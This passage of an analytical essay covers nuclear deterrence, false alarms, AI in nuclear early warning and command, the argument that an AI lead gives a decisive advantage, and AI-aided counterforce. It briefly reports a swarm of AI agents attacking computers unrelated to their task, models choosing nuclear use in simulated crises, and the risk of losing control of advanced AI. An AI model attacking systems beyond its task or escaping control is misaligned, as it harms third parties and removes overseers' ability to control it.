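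States face a trade-off between preventing such incidents and ensuring that they can retaliate. Locks and codes make unauthorised use harder, but an enemy that destroys the government may also kill the only people able to send the codes. Letting commanders act alone makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes a mistake like Savitsky's more likely to start a war.

### Misjudgment, and leaders who are hard to deter

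In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. An American intelligence board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the board found that Soviet leaders believed Washington wanted decisive superiority, possibly to strike first. Historians still disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to acting on that fear. The case counts against both mutual deterrence and the pursuit of superiority, because fear of American superiority made the exercise look threatening.

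Deterrence can fail against leaders who do not care about punishment, but such leaders are rarer than people expect. *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age* (2019) describes a common fear that new nuclear powers and terrorist groups cannot be deterred. Many Americans feared this about Mao, whose government turned out to be fairly cautious with its nuclear weapons. Terrorists are a more serious worry because they may have no territory to retaliate against.

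A ruler about to lose everything may also be hard to deter. On 26 October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba, although Cuba would probably not have survived the war. Khrushchev controlled the weapons and refused, but a leader in Castro's position today might have weapons of his own.

### Sagan, Waltz and the question of luck

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the way organisations work makes nuclear accidents likely in the long run. His argument has four main steps:

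1. Warning and command systems are too complex for their designers to foresee every way the parts may interact.
2. They work so quickly that operators may be unable to stop an error from spreading.
3. Safeguards add more parts, which can fail or conceal other failures.
4. Military organisations protect their reputations, so they blame a faulty part or a careless person and learn less than they should.

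The 1980 alarm supports the third step. The faulty chip put false numbers into a message that the warning centre sent continuously to test its circuits. The alarm also came only seven months after the 1979 alarm, which had led officials to make repairs.

Kenneth Waltz replied in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the book he and Sagan wrote as a debate. He thought Sagan paid too much attention to organisations and too little to the weapons' effect on leaders, who take unusual care because they know that one mistake could destroy their country. Waltz also thought new nuclear states could guard their small arsenals closely, and he pointed out that none of Sagan's accidents had led to war. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, was similarly confident. After the 1980 alarms, he told the president to expect more but said the people checking the data would prevent any irreversible step.

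Waltz's reply is a strong answer to the idea that leaders will gamble with nuclear weapons, but a weaker answer to the risk of false alarms, because a careful leader who believes an attack has begun may have good reason to launch.

Experts also disagree about why every incident ended safely. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report that the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas co-wrote, concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying the rules. Bruno Tertrais's *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge had been prudent, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war.

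Each explanation fits some of the cases. In 1979 several command posts checked independent sensors, and different officers would probably have reached the same conclusion. On B-59 the outcome seems to have depended on a blocked stairway and on which senior officer happened to be aboard. Petrov had sound reasons for dismissing the warning, but another officer might have passed it on.

Bennett notes that secrecy hides some cases, so the real number is presumably higher than the known one. The Soviet commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years, so a historian who judged the record safe in 1990 would not have known about it.

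### How small risks add up

If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the risk of deterrence failing is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure over 80 years is about 55 per cent. If the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent. People who disagree about whether deterrence is safe may therefore be disagreeing about an annual risk too small to estimate from experience.

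No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test. If the annual risk of such a war were 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be 46 per cent. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 93 per cent. The record therefore only about doubles the odds that the annual risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent. It is strong evidence only against annual risks above about 4 per cent.

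Published estimates have to rely on judgment where data is missing. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimated the annual probability that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to full-scale nuclear war at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. He started from about three dangerous events in 50 years, one of which had become such a crisis. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis of that kind would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use would lead to all-out war. Nobody has data for either step, and the whole width of his range comes from these two assumptions. Over 80 years, the probability would be between just under 2 per cent and about 33 per cent.

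Uncertainty about the annual risk of war under mutual deterrence affects the choice between deterrence and dominance. Suppose a ten-year bid for dominance raised the risk of war to 3 per cent a year, then eliminated the risk permanently. The bid would carry a 26 per cent chance of war. Mutual deterrence would reach the same cumulative risk in about 30 years at 1 per cent a year, and in about 300 years at 0.1 per cent. Someone who accepts the 1 per cent figure has some reason to risk a bid for dominance, if it really would end the danger, but at least as much reason to try less dangerous ways of lowering the risk first, such as ending launch on warning.

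### AI in warning and command

AI might help officers recognise false alarms. A system that compared satellite, radar and intelligence data in seconds would leave leaders more of the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, expects AI to improve early warning greatly. He thinks that, as long as the president alone decides whether to use the weapons, banning AI from the whole command system would be badly wrong.

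*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the main dangers of using AI to warn of nuclear attack. Engineers would have to train the system on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones. It might then fail in conditions nobody had simulated, much as the Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983. An enemy could also feed it false data. Officers may come to trust it more than their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias, and might then accept a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983.

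CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) adds that the danger depends partly on whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. This seems to be the most important design question. The American alarms ended because officers could compare the displays with separate sensors. Officers would lose that check if one AI system combined all the data and showed them only its conclusion.

AI may also leave leaders less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI-guided hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around radars, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. That may overstate the change for long-range attacks, because satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the weapon. But they cannot determine where a manoeuvring weapon will land, so leaders might know early that something was coming without knowing its target.

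Specialists disagree most about whether a government would let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that none would, because leaders do not hand over their most important decision. It dismisses a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, on the grounds that no state plans to put such models in charge. It also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Public requests are weak evidence about secret programmes, but the argument that leaders would want to keep this decision for themselves is strong.

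Kimball worries more about what happens before the decision. Commanders under pressure might choose from a list of options written by an algorithm, and the list might leave out a peaceful one. Keeping a human in charge is therefore necessary but not enough. The 1980 alarm supports this view. The warning centre reported within minutes that its sensors showed no attack, yet officers took about half an hour to end the alert.

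*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states confident that they could retaliate after a first strike will take fewer risks with automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, its partly automatic launch system, because it feared an American strike on its leaders. China similarly worries about a first strike aided by AI. A state that uses AI to threaten its rivals' ability to retaliate could therefore push them to automate their forces.

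### What governments have agreed about AI

The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar promises later that year. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, though it showed that both governments had the same intention.

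In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said competition for supremacy in AI would not affect this understanding. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

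The two governments give up little by making these promises, because neither wants a machine to start a war. The promises do not limit the use of AI in early warning or in advising leaders, where most specialists see the greater danger. Kimball proposes regular reports and independent audits of how militaries use AI in nuclear operations. Governments would find these harder to accept, because the reports and audits could reveal weaknesses in their warning systems.

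### Three nuclear rivals

China's build-up makes it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. Suppose Russia and China each have 1,000 warheads, and the United States wants 2,000 to match both. Each rival then faces an American force twice the size of its own, because the United States could aim all 2,000 at either of them. If both build up to 2,000 in response, American planners will want 4,000. Three nuclear-armed states cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined.

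A country can have a secure second strike without matching its rivals' arsenals. If 200 surviving warheads would deter Russia and another 200 would deter China, the United States needs 400 to survive an attack, however many warheads the other two have. With a third of its submarines in port, it would still have about 650 warheads at sea. The harder problem is a joint attack, or a second enemy that waits until the United States has used its weapons on the first. Those dangers justify keeping some warheads in reserve, but they are a stronger reason to make forces more survivable than to make them larger.

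A third nuclear power also makes mistakes more likely. American land-based missiles fired at North Korea or China would probably fly over Russia, whose officers would have minutes to decide whether Russia was the target. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the Shenzhen summit by saying it would be dangerous for the three leaders not to talk regularly (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). He was right about the need for talks, though China still refuses to discuss limits.

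### Abolition and shared restraint

Abolitionists reject both dominance and mutual deterrence. They argue that any constant annual risk of nuclear war, however small, eventually leads to one, so the only safe number of weapons is zero. A UN treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that Xi called for nuclear weapons to be prohibited and destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with China's 320 new silos.

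The main objection to abolishing nuclear weapons is that cheating would become extremely valuable. Ten hidden warheads mean little when a rival has thousands, but in a disarmed world they would give their owner a monopoly. Schelling warned in a 2009 essay that disarmed states would prepare to rebuild quickly, and that in a crisis each might race to finish first and attack the other's factories. Jonathan Schell had argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that this ability to rebuild could itself deter cheating. His system would give leaders weeks instead of minutes to correct a mistake, but it would work only if no state could rebuild much faster than the others.

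Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes another alternative in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence between groups, and from hierarchy, in which one ruler holds all the power. When weapons can destroy distant societies within minutes, separate states can no longer protect their people. A world empire with a nuclear monopoly would end the anarchy, but nobody could restrain the empire. Deudney therefore wants states to bind one another through shared institutions and mutual control of nuclear weapons, so that no government can use them quickly or alone.

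His model is the early United States, whose states gave some power to a federal government without making it all-powerful. But that union collapsed into civil war in 1861. Its members also shared a language and a recent revolution, while the United States, China and Russia have little in common and do not trust one another. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would accept the risks of the transition, and a shared system of control would face the same problem.

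States could begin Deudney's approach without a global institution by keeping warheads apart from missiles and letting rivals check that they remain apart. Nuclear missiles could then not be launched within minutes. China already keeps most of its warheads in storage, but it will probably continue to do so only if it believes the United States is not trying to disarm it.

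## The claim that a lead in AI makes a state secure

The view that the United States will be safe as long as it stays ahead of China in AI has more supporters in Washington than shared restraint does. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that losing the American lead would threaten national security.

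Neither man explained what winning would consist of. Talk of an AI race usually mixes three claims:

- A state must not fall far behind its rivals in the military use of AI.
- A state should keep a lasting lead in AI.
- The first state to build AGI or superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a large enough lead in technology and other strengths to achieve complete world domination. Whoever held it would be completely secure against other states, which no great power has ever been.

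The claim that a state must not fall far behind in AI needs the least evidence. It requires only that AI be an important part of military strength and that a large gap be dangerous. Under this claim, a close second place is good enough, and the claim can be true even if nobody builds AGI.

Anyone who recommends a lasting lead in AI has to show that first place makes a state noticeably safer than a close second, that the state can stay first without giving up too much, and that rivals will not respond in ways that cancel the gain. The claim that a lead gives a decisive advantage depends on a longer chain of events, and evidence that AI is useful in war supports only a small part of that chain.

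### Who holds which view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be decisive in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could then give a state as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and might overcome even nuclear deterrence.

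That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both as examples of the view it rejects.

The Trump administration's plans are more modest than their titles suggest. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 measures and mainly argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, who coordinated the plan, said the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive opinion site. A country could win this kind of race without being able to dominate other countries.

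In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up scientific research with AI. Its focus on research makes it much closer to an attempt at a lasting lead than to a bid for world domination. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. That project gave the United States a nuclear monopoly that lasted four years and won it few concessions.

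Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has defended a lead in AI for several reasons. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the technology's benefits with countries that joined, until even its rivals preferred to join.

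By September 2026, Amodei had become more worried about how fast AI was advancing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to slow down because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task. He still wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*), and he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

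Amodei values the lead partly because it gives American companies time to work on safety. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that, on this view, they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. This is a good argument for a lead, and it would hold even if no decisive advantage were possible. But the lead improves safety only if the United States is willing to slow down, and Trump called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

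The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China by more than American companies slow themselves. Amodei's hope for Chinese cooperation on a global slowdown is harder to reconcile with those controls. In an NPR report that KPBS republished, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what such cooperation would look like for Beijing while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

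Chinese critics also accuse Amodei of commercial motives. Anthropic does compete with cheaper Chinese models, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but does not make them false.

OpenAI's researchers have been more cautious than many of the politicians. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts and found none who were confident they could predict AI's effects. The researchers think a decisive advantage is possible if AI's abilities jump suddenly as computing power grows, and much less likely if they improve smoothly.

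China's government fears falling behind too. Its 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "generation gap" in technology, according to Brookings (2020). In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so it also wants to lead, at least economically.

Chinese officials argue against seeking a large military lead in AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked major countries in 2021 to refrain from pursuing "absolute military advantage" through AI, and repeated the request in a submission to the United Nations in April 2025. A Chinese arms control official later urged states at a summit on military AI to give up their obsession with such an advantage, although neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility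 Declaration*. While China is behind, the request would restrict it little and would mainly restrain the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to build AGI. That may be changing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that some foreign countries and organisations could now find software weaknesses at scale and threaten Chinese infrastructure.

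### The argument for a decisive advantage

Spelled out, the strongest claim has six premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leading state's lead therefore grows.
3. The lead lasts long enough to be useful.
4. The leading state turns it into military power.
5. That power overcomes its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
6. The leading state keeps control of its AI.

If all six premises are true, the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could disarm or subdue everyone else. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, should give all six together a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion improbable. But this calculation can mislead, because people who judge the premises one at a time may forget that a very rapid acceleration of research would make several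 of the later ones more likely.

Premise 5 depends mainly on whether AI could find hidden nuclear weapons or stop them in flight, and premise 6 on whether people can control systems more capable than themselves. The first four premises are about whether a leading state would ever get far enough ahead for those questions to arise.

### How far AI can speed up its own development

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could still treat rapid self-acceleration as a hypothesis. Amodei now reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. Premise 1 is therefore true in its basic form, though it is still uncertain how much progress will accelerate.

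The parts of AI research that AI cannot speed up will limit how fast the research can go. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, research would go only five times as fast. Large training runs may be among the slow parts, since they tie up scarce chips for weeks or months. AI can reduce this delay by finding more efficient methods, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

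Faster research can widen the gap in ability between two states without lengthening the lead in time. Suppose one state is six months ahead of another, and progress becomes ten times as fast once AI takes over most research. The leader reaches that point first and makes what would have been five years of progress at the old speed before its rival gets there. The rival's progress then speeds up too, so it is still only six months behind in time. When the leader's progress slows, the gap in ability shrinks again. The leader may therefore have a large but temporary advantage, and its value depends on how much the leader can do in six months.

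For the lead to grow when measured in time as well, the leader has to get through each stage faster than its rival does. More computing power could make this possible. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though counts vary and data centres differ greatly in size. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a tenfold advantage in AI computing would let a country make discoveries decisively faster, but nobody has good measurements yet.

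The size of the lead also matters. Advocates of racing often assume that once AI crosses some threshold, its owner can defeat anyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage may instead depend on how far ahead a state is. If capability rises in many steps, a state at step 30 might overwhelm a rival at step 15 but have little hope against one at step 29. The leader would then need a wide margin, which rivals could prevent by staying reasonably close.

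### How long a lead lasts

American leads over China in AI have so far been short. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that leading Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

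The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best publicly available American ones, though KPBS reports that they are just as capable by some measures. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite export controls. Comparing public models may understate the American lead, because companies use stronger models internally before releasing them.

Leads in AI are short partly because copying is easier than inventing. A company can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had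 already asked for tighter controls in July because it thought distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap.

Distillation lets a follower catch up but does little to help it overtake, because the follower's model learns mainly what the leader's model can already do. A leading company could also prevent distillation by keeping its best models secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them, which pays for much of the next generation. A government willing to cover that loss might keep its lead for longer than a company could.

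Spies can steal a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would reliably stop the best-funded state operations. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

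The history of the bomb suggests that theft tends to shorten a lead rather than end it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. David Holloway, in his history of the Soviet programme, estimates that the bomb would have taken until 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors.

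Anyone who steals an AI model needs chips to run many copies of it. If having more chips let the United States do research three times as fast as a rival, then a year after stealing the best American model, the rival would have fallen behind again, by two years of research at its own pace. It could steal the next model too if American security had not improved.

Computing power is probably the most durable part of the American lead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But NDTV reports that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that China can respond to tighter controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. China is also trying to build its own supply of chips.

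Amodei believes his proposed measures would significantly widen the lead over the next three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), Chinese criticism reprinted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He may be right, since the record under looser controls does not show what stricter ones would do. But leads so far have lasted months, and a decisive advantage would require a break from that pattern.

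### From a better model to a stronger force

Even a long lead in AI does not protect a state until its armed forces can use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Small drones show how much work it takes to turn an idea into a military force. By the early 2010s hobbyists were racing drones with live video goggles, and in 2016 and 2017 Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq. Every army could see the possibilities, yet Ukraine began to use explosive racing drones in large numbers only in 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion. It first had to obtain motors and batteries, many of them Chinese, set up workshops, train pilots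 and work out how to use drones alongside artillery and infantry. In 2024 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems and built more than a million drones.

Russia adapted almost as quickly. Both sides jammed the other's radio signals, and in 2024 Russia began to control drones through long optical fibres, which jamming cannot affect. Ukraine was using them too within about a year. Pruet and colleagues note that the war has undermined old assumptions about whether large weapons can survive. But each new technique gave its inventor an advantage for only a few months, and by the end of 2025 neither army had turned such an advantage into a decisive victory.

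Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that Russia and Ukraine were close technological rivals who bought many of the same parts, so their war is weak evidence about the effects of a much wider gap. But his own example of a wide gap, the 1991 Gulf War, is less clear than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that coalition technology was so devastating largely because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig proper positions, and that a skilled enemy would have suffered less from the same weapons.

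A delay in building forces does not by itself erase a lead, because the rival faces a delay too. Suppose the leader gains a new AI capability L months before its rival. The leader needs T months to turn it into a working force, and the rival needs R months. The leader's force then has no equal for

L + R − T months.

| Lead in AI | Leader's time to build a force | Rival's time to build a force | Result |
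|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | Leader ahead by 6 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 18 months | Both ready together |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | Rival ahead by 6 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | Leader ahead by 12 months |

The numbers are invented, but the third case is a real concern for the United States. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warned that China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. China already makes most of the world's small drones and many of their parts. If China came to dominate drone warfare, its factories might be a larger cause than its AI models, and a better American model would not replace the factories the United States lacks. Bauschard argues more broadly that energy, minerals, engineers and supply lines also determine what a country can do with AI.

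States that invent a weapon often fail to make the best use of it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, argues that a country's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than being first to discover it.

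Some military leads have lasted much longer. The American F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed in 2017. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are too complex to copy from stolen plans, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers. AI might make copying easier, however, if it can give a follower the know-how its own engineers lack.

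Scientific discoveries could also produce weapons that nobody has planned for. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of advances, but navies would have designed their submarines for a much slower pace. The example assumes that AI can speed up experiments at sea as well as thinking. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a new submarine detector has to work from a ship or aircraft in bad weather, and a navy then has to buy enough of them.

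Cyberattack is the best candidate for a rapid advantage, because new software can be used without first being manufactured. Mitre and Predd give the example of a first cyberstrike so thorough that the victim could not respond in kind. Such a strike might disable power grids and military networks within hours. It would be less likely to disable weapons that can operate without those networks, and the victim could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses beforehand. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects in war, even when leading cyber powers were fighting. That evidence predates AI that can find weaknesses on today's scale, so it is only moderately reassuring.

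A sudden "wonder weapon" of this kind is only one of Mitre and Predd's five problems. The others are a gradual shift in the balance of power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as countries compete. A lead could help with the shift in power and might let the leading country develop defences sooner. But staying ahead of China does little to stop a terrorist with a capable model, and rushing to stay ahead could make uncontrolled AI and instability worse.

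### The best reply to the doubts

Advocates of a lead can accept nearly all these doubts, because their argument doesn't require a decisive advantage to be likely. If a rival with such an advantage would permanently subjugate other states, even a modest chance of that may justify a large effort to prevent it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead in AI that "nothing else would matter".

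Let u be the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage if a state makes no special effort to lead, and v the chance if it does. With H as the harm and C as the full cost of the effort, the effort is worthwhile when

(u − v)H > C.

Suppose that staying ahead lowers the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that the harm would be 100. The state should then be willing to pay up to 6 to stay ahead. If 6 were a few per cent of national income for several years, many governments would pay it, and they have spent more on armies that never fought.

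The reply is strong, but anyone who worries about small chances of disaster should also count any extra danger created by trying to stay ahead. If that effort raised the chance of an equally bad war or loss of control over AI by six percentage points, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit.

The reply is also a better argument for staying close to a rival than for staying ahead of it. If a decisive advantage requires a wide gap, a state can deny one to its rival by staying a close second, which is cheaper than leading and alarms the rival less. The state would need to be first only if a narrow lead could be decisive. A state's leaders cannot be sure which is true, which is a reasonable argument for aiming somewhat ahead of the rival to allow for mistakes. It does not justify Amodei's lead "as large as possible", because every extra month of lead gives the rival more reason to fear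 that it is about to be dominated.

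## Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate

A lead in AI would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival only if the rival could no longer retaliate. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to prevent retaliation. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever the rival launches. These methods can support one another. Delaying the order to fire gives the attacker longer to hunt for launchers, and good missile defences can intercept missiles from the few launchers it misses. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will help with all three methods but probably won't make retaliation impossible.

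### Finding and destroying every weapon

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies mainly listen for submarines, but modern ones are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI might find submarines by combining signals that are weak evidence separately, such as a faint sound, a slight disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field and a wake visible to satellite radar. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that a patch of sea contains a submarine, and each of three independent signals is 20 times as likely to appear if one is there as if not. Detecting all three would raise the chance to about 7 per cent, and a fourth such signal would raise it to about 62 per cent. An underwater drone could then go to the spot and follow the submarine.

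Using AI to find submarines by combining sensor signals works only if the signals are genuine and independent. A navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy adds that watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot travel far or communicate secretly. Some sensors would also have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

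Tom Stefanick, who has studied anti-submarine warfare since the 1980s, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years, according to Winter-Levy. The forecast is more reassuring for the United States than for China. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that China has only six missile submarines, and cites a Chinese scholar who thinks they perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Chinese submarines also have to pass through gaps in the island chain between Japan and the Philippines to reach the open Pacific. Soviet submarines had to pass through similar gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which helped the US Navy track them.

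Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at finding a known kind of vehicle in images. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so foreign analysts have plenty of pictures to train the software on. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data than human analysts can examine, so better software could improve the search without new sensors.

China could respond cheaply. Lalwani cites work by the researcher Thomas MacDonald, who suggests netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on satellites to open gaps in their coverage. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and the attacker's software correctly identifies 99 per cent of the launchers and misidentifies only 5 per cent of the decoys as launchers. The attacker has enough warheads to hit the 99 launchers and 45 decoys, but one launcher survives. AI may therefore greatly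 reduce the number of warheads an attack wastes and still leave the attacker open to retaliation.

### Disabling command and communications

The American command network contains more than 150 systems, including radars, airborne command posts and satellites that detect missile launches. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would not make these bunkers easier to destroy, because the difficulty is getting through the rock above them, not finding them.

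AI could make more difference through cyberattack. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command, and also the hardest to assess. China Brief reports that analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology thought such attacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons.

An attacker would have trouble knowing whether its software would work. Testing it on the real network would risk discovery, so the attacker would have to test it on a copy built from incomplete knowledge. The attacker would probably also need long access to the network, during which the defender's AI might find the intrusion. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon recommends cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks more rigorously and using printed tables of random codes. Submarines and mobile launchers would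 still need radio, so the defender could not remove every point of entry, but even a successful attack might only delay retaliation.

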